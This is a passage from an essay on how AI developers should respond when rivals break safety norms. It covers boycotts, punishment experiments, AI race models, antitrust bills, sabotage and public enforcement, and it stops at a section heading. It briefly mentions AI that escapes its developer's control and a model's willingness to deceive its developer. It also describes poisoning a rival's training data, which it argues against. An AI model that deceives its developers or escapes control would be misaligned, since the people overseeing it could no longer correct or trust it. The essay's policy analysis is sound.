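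This approach is seriously limited because a company can't single out a violator who uses a false name. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said that it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and bans on individual accounts are almost useless. The company can still filter everyone's requests by subject, but it then has to defend the filter as a general precaution whose benefits justify the burden on innocent users, much as it defends its biology filters. Willison thinks that Anthropic should drop the restriction on AI research. That seems too strong if the model would greatly help careless developers, but Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe that risk is.

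Avon has an easier task, since it knows who Birch is and has Birch's admission in writing.

OpenAI dealt more directly with Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX now owns. On August 28, 2026, it announced plans to stop supplying Cursor with models. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, based on past experience, it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX will keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor therefore knew it was losing access and could look for another supplier.

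As a response to a violation, though, the refusal has weaknesses. OpenAI bases it on a prediction about terms of service and does not mention a safety norm. SpaceX also owns xAI, an OpenAI competitor. Reuters' *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) describes a years-long feud between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that led to a trial over Musk's $150 billion lawsuit. Some of the loss will fall on programmers who use Cursor and have no part in the feud. Under the rule proposed for Avon, OpenAI would also have to tell SpaceX which past conduct it objects to and what would change its mind.

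### Withdrawing labour

Employees can withhold their own work, and losing it may hurt a developer more than losing access to a rival's software. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. He also discloses his own interest in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire such people.

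The call is addressed to staff at every frontier company, including any that have kept all their promises, so it is not a response to a particular violation. Whether following it would help depends on who leaves. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 80 of whom work on safety, and that 60 of the safety researchers and 40 of the others resign. The company loses 75% of its safety researchers but only about 4% of the rest. It can build models almost as fast as before, but has far fewer people to check them.

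If nearly all researchers refused to work for companies that broke safety norms, the threat alone would deter most violations. If only the most careful refuse, the violators may become more careless. A boycott that only half of companies join has the same problem. Bengio's best reply is that the safety teams achieve too little for their loss to matter much, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he is right.

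It also matters where departing employees go. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If he is right, moving to a rival developer would achieve little, while an outside evaluator can put pressure on all the companies.

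Instead of resigning, an engineer at Birch could take the less drastic step of telling her managers that she will not work on selling the new model until somebody has assessed it, but will gladly help with the assessment. Her managers would know what she was refusing to do and what would make her resume the work, and Birch would keep an employee who cares whether the tests happen. She may lose her job, so the ideal code probably permits this kind of refusal more often than it requires it.

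Avon should be careful about hiring from Birch. It can consider anyone who applies, but if it seeks out Birch's safety testers, Birch will take even longer to produce the assessment Avon has been demanding.

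## Penalties imposed by rivals acting alone or together

When Avon pauses joint research or withholds early access to its next model, Birch loses favours that Avon never owed it. To penalise Birch, Avon would go further and try to make it worse off than if the two companies had never dealt with each other. Avon could sell its model below cost to Birch's customers, campaign for an industry body to expel Birch, or press chip suppliers to stop selling to it.

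Whether the ideal code should let competitors impose such penalties depends partly on how people use the power to punish one another. Economists and psychologists have spent decades using laboratory games to study peer punishment, in which members of a group penalise each other at their own expense.

### Punishing free riders

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known of these experiments for *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money a round. Students could put any amount into a common project and keep the rest. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so contributing a unit cost the contributor 0.6 units but paid the group 1.6 in total. If everybody contributed everything, each student would finish the round with 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

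In half of the 12 rounds, students could also punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. A student could give up one unit to take three from another. No two students were in the same group twice, so a punisher could not profit from making somebody behave better. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once. In about three-quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 units, whereas about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it.

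A rule consequentialist also has to count the losses from punishment. One unit spent on it removes four units from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target, whereas an extra unit contributed adds only 0.6. The punishment is worthwhile only if it leads to at least 4/0.6, or about 6.7, extra units of contributions. That is more likely when people deal with each other for a long time. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50, and found that punishment clearly raised earnings in the long games. Once players expect punishment, the threat is mostly enough to keep them contributing, and few people have to spend units on punishing.

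### Punishing cooperators

People don't always punish free riders. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 people, mostly students, in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of 20 units in Athens to 18.0 in Boston.

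Much of the difference came from how often people punished those who had contributed as much as they had, or more. This was rare in Boston but common in Athens and Muscat. Some of it was probably revenge, since people who had lost money in one round could guess that a high contributor was responsible. Such punishment was more common in societies where surveys found weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

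AI developers have similar motives. A company that publishes unusually thorough assessments makes its rivals look careless, and they may want to punish it for that. A rule that let competitors penalise "irresponsible" conduct would give them an excuse to do so, so any penalty should depend on a norm that existed before the dispute.

### Whether punishers gain, and how their targets respond

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber and colleagues had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could cooperate, defect, or punish by paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. Adding the option to punish raised cooperation but not average earnings. The students who earned most rarely punished, and usually answered a defection by defecting themselves.

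This is only a correlation, because a student who happened to meet several defectors would have earned less and had more reason to punish. But the correlation fits the view that Avon should usually stop doing Birch favours before it considers accepting a loss to hurt Birch.

Targets can also retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players punish back, and they did so about a quarter of the time. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. Birch could retaliate in many ways, such as by suing Avon, hiring away its engineers or searching its old releases for lapses.

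Later work has confirmed that punishment raises contributions in public goods games, but has not confirmed that it leaves players better off. A 2011 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange found that rewards and punishments raised cooperation by statistically indistinguishable amounts. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), by Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues, reports a much larger test, with 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. The best predictor of that effect was whether players could communicate.

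### From students to companies

These games are good evidence that people will pay to punish, that some of them punish the wrong targets, and that retaliation can ruin the whole arrangement. They are poor evidence of how large these effects would be among AI developers. The students played for small sums and saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and the experimenters guaranteed that each unit spent on punishment would take three from the target. Avon can't see what happens inside Birch or be sure how much a penalty would hurt it.

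The most important difference is that the students gained nothing directly from the target's loss, whereas Avon would probably win some of Birch's customers. That makes Avon more willing to punish but less trustworthy as a judge of who deserves it. The games also had no bystanders, such as a hospital that could lose software it relies on when Birch is punished.

A rule that gave competitors a general power to penalise each other would therefore do badly even if most of them were sincere. The better rule lets them criticise and report violators and withhold their own favours, but lets them deliberately inflict losses only if the violator agreed to the penalty in advance. For instance, Avon and Birch could sign a contract requiring either company to pay $1 million to an independent testing laboratory if it misses an assessment deadline. Neither would profit from accusing the other, because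 the laboratory would receive the money.

### Second-order free riding and metanorms

Even these milder responses take money and staff. Cedar might test its own models carefully but leave Avon to check Birch's website, write to the Attorney General and deal with Birch's lawyers. This is second-order free riding, which means following the primary rule but leaving others to enforce it. If every developer does this, violators face no response even though nearly everyone disapproves of them.

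The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a possible remedy in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). His computer simulation had 20 players, each with a level of boldness and vengefulness. A player who defected gained 3 points and took 1 from each of the others. Bold players defected even when others were likely to see them. Anyone who saw a defection could punish it, and vengeful players did so more often. Each punishment took 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. After each generation, high scorers had two offspring and low scorers had none, with occasional mutations.

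Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. The norm against defecting became partly established in only one run. In two others, players became bold and almost never punished defectors. In the remaining two, players had little boldness but also little vengefulness, which left nothing to stop bold players from spreading later.

He then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. A player who saw a defection and ignored it could now lose 9 points to anyone who noticed. To see why this matters, let *S* be the chance that any given player notices and *V* the chance that this player punishes. Besides the defector and the player who did nothing, there are 18 others, so ignoring a defection has an expected cost of

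18 × *S* × *V* × 9 = 162*SV*

A player who punishes loses 2 points, which is less than the loss from not punishing whenever *SV* is above 2/162, or about 1.2%. With the metanorm, the norm against defecting became established in all five runs. But if nobody is vengeful at the start, *V* is zero and the metanorm has no effect.

José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation for *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and found the results much less reliable than they had seemed. They could get the opposite outcomes by running the model longer, slightly changing some parameters, or replacing arbitrary assumptions with equally reasonable ones. A norm can decay in such a model because once nobody defects, players who would never punish do as well as those who would. Vengefulness can then drift down until players once again gain by defecting.

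A strong metanorm would be risky among developers anyway. If Avon penalised Cedar for not penalising Birch, a disagreement about Birch would become a dispute among all three, which is how the harshest reputation norms fail. A mild metanorm seems safer, under which other developers could criticise Cedar if it never contributed to enforcement, but not penalise it.

### How much enforcement each developer owes

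That criticism is fair only if Cedar had a share of the work and failed to do it. Suppose that monitoring releases and paying an outside evaluator to investigate suspicious ones costs $12 million a year. Three developers follow the norm, Avon, Cedar and a smaller company called Dale, and their revenues are in the ratio 3:2:1. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue seems fair, because larger companies can afford more and probably gain more from public trust in the industry. Avon would then owe $6 million, Cedar $4 million and Dale $2 million.

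If Cedar refuses to pay, the philosopher Liam Murphy's theory of beneficence suggests that nobody else has to make up the difference, because each person owes only what they would owe if everyone did their part. Avon would still owe $6 million, and enforcement would be $4 million short. Hooker and Fletcher reject this limit. If Avon and Dale take over Cedar's $4 million in the ratio 3:1, Avon owes $9 million and Dale $3 million.

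Hooker's limit on total self-sacrifice stops this from going on forever. The limit applies to everything an agent gives up over time, so neither Avon nor those who want its help can consider each violation separately. Suppose Avon's limit is $20 million over some period and it has already spent $13 million on other duties to help. It then owes only $7 million of the $9 million. If Dale pays its $3 million, the three companies' enforcement budget is still $2 million short, and they will have to investigate fewer releases or ask the state to do more.

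| | Everyone pays | Cedar refuses | Cedar refuses and Avon is near its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avon | $6m | $9m | $7m |
| Cedar | $4m | $0 | $0 |
| Dale | $2m | $3m | $3m |
| **Total** | **$12m** | **$12m** | **$10m** |

The cost of testing Avon's own models does not count towards its limit, because testing is part of its duty not to injure people. Money that Avon spends to win customers from Birch does not count either, because Avon expects to get it back.

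Hooker never states the limit on self-sacrifice as an amount, and it is hard to say what self-sacrifice means for a company, because its losses fall on shareholders and staff. One reasonable upper bound is the point at which enforcement takes staff away from the company's own safety work, because a developer that neglects its own assessments to check everyone else's makes the public less safe.

### Graduated sanctions

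In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries. The systems that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness and number of a person's offences. In some Japanese villages, patrols that caught somebody taking wood or grass out of season could demand a little cash or saké. Serious or persistent offenders could lose their access to the commons, and the village might eventually shun them.

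Ostrom thought a small first penalty was useful even if it seems too weak to deter anyone. It reminds the offender of the rule, and it reassures everyone else that someone is watching, which matters because most people will keep a rule only while they think others are keeping it too. It also avoids embittering a normally honest person who broke the rule in an emergency.

Light penalties also suit cases where the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a light penalty does 3 units of good if the company has been careless and 2 units of harm if it has not. A heavy penalty does 8 units of good if the company has been careless, but 20 units of harm if it has not, because it could ruin an innocent company.

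| Penalty | Value if 70% likely to be careless | Value if 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Heavy | −0.4 | 6.6 |

At a 70% probability that the company is careless, the light penalty does some good on average and the heavy one does harm. If the company's next release shows a warning sign eight times as common among careless companies as among careful ones, the probability rises to 56/59, or about 95%, and the heavy penalty becomes the better choice. With these figures, the switch should come at about 78%. A graduated rule gives roughly the same result without anyone having to do the calculation, since each further offence is usually also further evidence of whether the company is careless.

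Ostrom's villagers could safely wait for a second offence, because one person cutting wood early does not destroy a forest. A single AI model, however, might do irreparable damage, so developers should separate penalties from precautions. A first breach may deserve only a light penalty, but Avon should still report a grave danger at once.

### Models of an AI race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have built mathematical models of what happens when AI developers punish or reward one another. In the basic model, from *To Regulate or Not* (2020), teams race for a large prize. An unsafe team skips precautions and works *s* times as fast as a safe team that takes them, but it runs a risk *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything.

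In this example, a safe team that wins the prize alone earns an average of 12 units per round. Unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, so one that wins alone and avoids disaster earns an average of 18 units per round. Two evenly matched teams split the prize. For simplicity, the example assumes that the precautions only slow a team down.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one |
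|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 each | 7.2 each | 14.4 against 0 |
| 60% | 6 each | 3.6 each | 7.2 against 0 |
| 90% | 6 each | 0.9 each | 1.8 against 0 |

At 60%, both teams would be better off if both were safe, but each does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. At 90%, a team facing a safe rival does better by being safe. At 20%, the teams as a group do better by being unsafe.

The boundaries follow from the same payoffs. Two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones if (1 − *p*)*s* > 1, or equivalently if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. A team that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival does better by being unsafe if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, the teams need outside pressure only if the risk is between about 33% and 78%.

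In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and colleagues let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which also slows the safe teams. Between the two boundaries, this can make safe behavior spread if the punishment slows the violator enough. Below the lower boundary, punishment can force teams to take precautions that aren't worth taking, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They also tried rewards, with safe teams speeding each other up. In several scenarios this made development safe and faster, and it did not cause over-regulation.

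In this model, a disaster hurts only the team that causes it, not the public. Suppose that in the 20% row a disaster also harms outsiders by *L* units a round. Two unsafe teams are then worth 7.2 − 0.2*L* each, which is less than 6 if *L* is above 6 (half the value of the prize). A failed photo-editing app will not harm outsiders that much, but a frontier model that helps someone release a pathogen could harm them far more. Over-regulation is therefore a smaller worry for frontier models than it appears from the original numbers, though it is a real one for minor rules about harmless products.

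In a further model, from *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), teams choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those that break the promise are punished. The results were good at every level of risk Han and colleagues considered, because teams with good reason to move quickly could decline to promise. This supports penalties that companies accept in advance, like the payment to a testing laboratory. But when a company endangers outsiders, it should not be able to escape every penalty by promising nothing.

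Avon could apply the finding about rewards fairly easily by sharing its testing software with any developer that publishes its assessments on time, including Birch once it starts doing so.

### The dressmakers' boycott

A penalty from one company may have little effect on Birch if it can buy the same things from Cedar. Avon could prevent this by agreeing with Cedar and Dale that none of them will supply Birch until it publishes the missing assessment. Lawyers call this a group boycott, and in the United States it would probably be illegal.

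The leading case involves a group of American dress manufacturers in the 1930s who were angry that others copied their designs and sold the copies more cheaply. They called this "style piracy", although they admitted that no patent or copyright protected their work. Through the Fashion Originators' Guild, they agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies.

The Guild enforced the boycott thoroughly, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Fashion Originators Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). Its 176 dressmakers sold more than 60% of higher-priced women's garments, so most shops needed some of their goods. The Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect the racks, ran tribunals with a right of appeal to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its own members and fined those who sold to banned shops. It listed the shops that cooperated on white cards and the rest on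 red cards. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because Guild members threatened to stop selling to them if they refused.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Guild had wanted to prove that its boycott was reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, shops and customers from copying, but the Court held that the FTC was right to exclude this evidence. It added that even if copying designs broke the law of every state, that would not justify private companies in combining to suppress it. Avon therefore couldn't defend a joint boycott by proving that Birch had violated SB 53.

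Copied dresses don't endanger anyone. Judges have also since become more willing to weigh the benefits of some joint refusals to deal against their harm to competition, an approach known as the rule of reason. But safety arguments have a poor record even under that approach. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures.

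Rule consequentialists have good reasons to support a strict rule here. The Guild's members wrote its rules, and the Guild also limited the discounts they could offer and helped to regulate the dates of special sales, even though its inspectors and appeals looked like a careful system for punishing only the guilty. Competitors who can punish violators jointly will be tempted to use that power for other purposes. If a boycott does 10 units of good when its target endangers the public and 15 units of harm when the target is just a cheaper rival, permitting boycotts is worthwhile only if more than 15/25, or 60%, of the targets are dangerous. Established companies can't be expected to choose targets that accurately when they profit from their mistakes.

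### The Schiff and Banks bill

Congress is considering a bill that would exempt some joint work on AI safety from competition law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two members of the House. Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, including "distillation" (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

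The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers risks well beyond espionage, including AI that helps people build biological weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes its developer's control. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks, including software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first told the Department of Justice which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

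The bill therefore covers more than information, but it contains no provision for penalising violators.

| What Avon might do | Would the bill exempt it? |
|---|---|
| Warn Cedar that a flaw in Birch's model helps cyberattackers | Yes, if the purpose is security |
| Lend Birch staff to help fix the flaw | Yes, if the purpose is security |
| Agree with Cedar to delay both companies' next models because of a covered risk | Yes, after notice to the Department of Justice |
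| Agree with Cedar to stop supplying Birch | Probably not |
| Agree on a fine for any company that breaks a joint delay | Unclear |

The answer about a boycott is only "probably" because the bill rules out boycotting under the exemption for information and assistance, but does not repeat this for agreements to delay or limit AI. Avon's lawyers could argue that a joint refusal to supply Birch limits the "use" of AI. They would then have to prove that its exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose, which would be very hard for two companies that sell competing models. Even if they succeeded, the Attorney General could seek an injunction by showing that the boycott was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by cutting Birch off from safety tests.

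The uncertainty about fines matters too, because companies that agree to a delay need a way to respond if a member cheats. The simplest response is to let the agreement lapse, so the others may resume development. They would not be matching down as long as they kept testing their models.

The bill's sponsors have also tried to attach the exemption to other legislation. An earlier version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have exempted exchanges of information for coordinating delays, whereas the July bill exempts agreements outright. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

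### The dispute over an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by members of a group that advised the bill's sponsors, is the fullest defence of the bill. It argues that company lawyers now block even harmless cooperation because the law is unclear and official advice can take months. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. Guidance from the authorities would help but would not protect companies from private lawsuits.

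*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down. The alleged coordination took place largely in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other companies responded in agreement the same day. The subscribers object only to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to any company slowing down by itself.

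Opponents suspect that the companies mostly want protection from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view of their request for a broad exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

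Many competition experts take a position in between. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of them whether companies that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as a letter from the Department of Justice about a specific plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

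There is a fairly good case for a narrow exemption for sharing warnings and agreeing on delays, because hesitation can be dangerous and the companies would bear the burden of proof. The case is much weaker for joint penalties, because selfish rivals may penalize the wrong company, whereas a warning about a flaw is useful even if the company that sends it has selfish motives.

Avon should therefore decide how to treat Birch without asking Cedar about its plans. It can publish its own policy on violators, but it should not invite competitors to adopt the same one, since the subscribers' lawsuit shows that public statements can become evidence of an agreement. If Avon thinks only joint action would work, it should take the plan to the Department of Justice before raising it with Cedar.

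### Sabotage

A few of Avon's engineers might prefer something quicker, such as breaking into Birch's systems to delete the model or planting misleading text on websites from which Birch collects training data. The ideal code should forbid such sabotage for reasons beyond its illegality.

One reason is that Avon can't control who gets hurt. Birch's customers may use the model to schedule ambulances or translate for patients. Tampering with training data might damage the model's safeguards without making it less capable, and Birch, which skipped its last assessment, might release the model without noticing.

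Permission to sabotage would also extend to everyone who sincerely believed they had a good enough reason. Suppose that there are ten developers, and that each has an independent 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that it must sabotage a rival to prevent a disaster. The probability that at least one of them attacks an innocent company is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

When any member of a group can act alone, the member most convinced that action is justified effectively decides for everyone, and that member is often the one making the largest mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem "the unilateralist's curse". Victims of sabotage would also retaliate, and because sabotage works best in secret, they would often have to guess who was responsible.

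The engineers might appeal to the rule about preventing disasters. If Birch were about to release a model that would almost certainly help someone start a pandemic, breaking into its servers could seem a small wrong. But Avon would almost never have evidence that strong about a competitor's unreleased model, and if it did, it could show it to officials, who acted within a day of Amazon's report about Anthropic. Sabotage would probably achieve less than reporting, since Birch keeps backups. Its managers would lose a few weeks restoring them and then be under even more pressure to skip the next assessment.

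## Supporting laws and public enforcement

Avon may criticise Birch, report it and stop doing it favours, but none of this will stop a developer that makes enough money by skipping its tests. Stopping such a developer may require a heavy penalty, and the ideal code would usually have a public body impose it.

### Why heavy penalties belong to public bodies

John Locke gave the classic argument for public enforcement in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagined people living without a government, where anyone may punish a person who breaks the moral law. Locke thought they would punish badly, because people who judge their own cases favour themselves and their friends. They would also lack a settled law that everyone knows, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out a sentence.

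AI developers lack the same safeguards when they punish one another. Birch can look up the maximum fine in SB 53 before it releases a model, but it can only guess what Avon or Cedar might do to it. Unlike a rival, the Attorney General also gains no customers by suing Birch. In the earlier example, biased competitors made too many false accusations, and a heavy penalty makes such mistakes much worse.

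Enforcement power matters most against developers that accept no norm. They won't sign a contract that makes them pay for a missed assessment, as Avon and Birch might, but a government can fine them whether or not they agree with the rule.

Public enforcement is slow and expensive, so the code would not require it for every violation. If a company posts an assessment nine days late, a correction and some criticism are probably enough.

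### When the authorities fail

Locke saw a problem with his own argument. Absolute monarchs, he wrote, "are but men", so people gain little by making a ruler their judge if he is just as biased as they are and answers to nobody.

Officials can also be slow. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and by then the company had released a new flagship model. Or officials can act too quickly, as when the White House gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to disable its newest models. There may also be no authority clearly in charge, as LawAI found with catastrophic AI risks at the US federal level.

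Officials' failure alone doesn't justify rivals taking over, because a weak regulator doesn't make Avon a better judge of Birch. Suppose, as before, that a heavy penalty does 8 units of good when the target is guilty and 20 units of harm when it is innocent. Slow officials penalise three guilty companies and no innocent ones, for a total of +24. Rivals penalise eight guilty companies and four innocent ones, for a total of 64 − 80 = −16. The rivals would have to cut their mistakes to two just to match the officials.

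These figures are invented, and very corrupt officials could do worse than rivals. But Avon's best response to a weak regulator is usually to help strengthen it.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker analysed punishment as a price in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who cares only about money will break a rule if the gain is greater than the expected penalty. To deter such a person, the law needs

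*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of being penalised, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the violation.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a developer has a one-in-two chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the fine deters only violations that gain the developer less than that. Suppose Birch gains $100 million by releasing its model early. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter the release. Under the current cap, California could reach that total only by proving more than 200 separate violations.

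A regulator can also reduce the gain from breaking a rule. Suppose Birch would earn its $100 million at $10 million a week over ten weeks, but the regulator halts sales after three weeks if it catches Birch. Birch then keeps $30 million if caught and $100 million if not. The table shows the fine needed to deter Birch.

| Chance of being caught | Fine alone | Fine plus a halt after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
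| 10% | $1,000 million | $930 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $130 million |
| 90% | $111 million | $41 million |

Halting sales does little when the regulator seldom catches violators. With good detection and a quick halt to sales, a $41 million fine is as effective as a $1 billion fine imposed on one violator in ten.

The basic calculation omits several deterrents. Birch may lose customers who no longer trust it, and anyone its model injures may sue. A court can also order Birch to change its conduct, and California is seeking an injunction as well as money in its case against OpenAI. Managers who have internalized the rule would feel guilty about breaking it, even for $100 million. All of this makes SB 53 a stronger deterrent than its fines alone would be. But a fine three years away worries managers less than one due next month, and the managers who skip a test may have left by the time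 the company pays.

Very large fines have limits. A company worth $1 billion can't pay a $10 billion fine, so raising the fine from $1 billion to $10 billion doesn't deter it any further. If its model could do more damage than the company is worth, fines alone give it too little reason to be careful, so someone has to check the model before release. A fixed fine of $200 million could also ruin a small company that a court wrongly convicts.

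Tying the maximum fine to revenue reduces the last problem. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. If the company expects a 50% chance of being fined that amount, the fine is enough to deter a violation that would gain it just under $150 million. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and by September 1 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

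### Ways of supporting enforcement

The least controversial way for Avon to support enforcement is to give evidence, as it does in its letter to the Attorney General. Avon can also accept outside audits before any law requires them. This places a burden on Avon and gives officials a trial run, from which they might learn, for example, that auditors need four weeks instead of two.

Backing a bill is more powerful and easier to abuse. Avon knows things about testing that legislators don't, but it may ask them to require exactly the tests it already runs. A bill that binds Avon as strictly as Birch is better than one that exempts Avon, although the same rules can affect developers very differently.

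Funding political campaigns is the most dubious form of support. Suppose a law would earn Avon $500 million and cost a million customers $600 each, or $600 million in total. Few customers will donate to stop a law that costs them $600, while Avon could easily spend $50 million to pass it. If every developer may do this, developers will tend to get the laws they pay for. The ideal code would probably allow Avon to pay for open advocacy of a named bill, but be much stricter about money for candidates who will later regulate Avon.

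### The proposals of late 2026

Between September and December 2026, companies and governments proposed several plans for controlling frontier AI. The plans differ most in who would detect a violation, who would decide how to respond, and what would happen to the violator.

| Plan | Who detects | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's safety team and an auditor it hires | The company and its board | No set penalty |
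| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators, who need no licence | A court | It can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles | Evaluators inside the company, and government or licensed testers | The government | It can block a release or a training run |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Each developer | Each developer | No set penalty |
| Manchester Compact | Independent checkers, not yet chosen | Not settled | Not settled |

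### The White House accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists four commitments: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to run them, an external auditor to verify that the controls work, and an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs. Several of the companies' practices already matched these commitments.

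The companies added deadlines in December. By the end of the month, each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies' commitment on board committees is the weakest, since they only "aim" to hold a meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord also has no penalties for missed deadlines.

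Dates still help, because if Birch had signed and had no auditor on January 1, anyone could see that it had broken its word. A signatory might also face legal trouble, since the FTC can sue companies that deceive the public and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the dates. But the suit would be about deception, and nobody has promised to bring one.

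A bad audit is harder to spot than a missing one, and an auditor who wants a company's business next year has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

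Smoke is easier to measure than an AI model's willingness to deceive its developer, so repeat measurements might not work as well for AI. The other two changes would transfer easily. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an official could draw lots to assign auditors to companies.

### Anthropic's leaked bill and Amodei's principles

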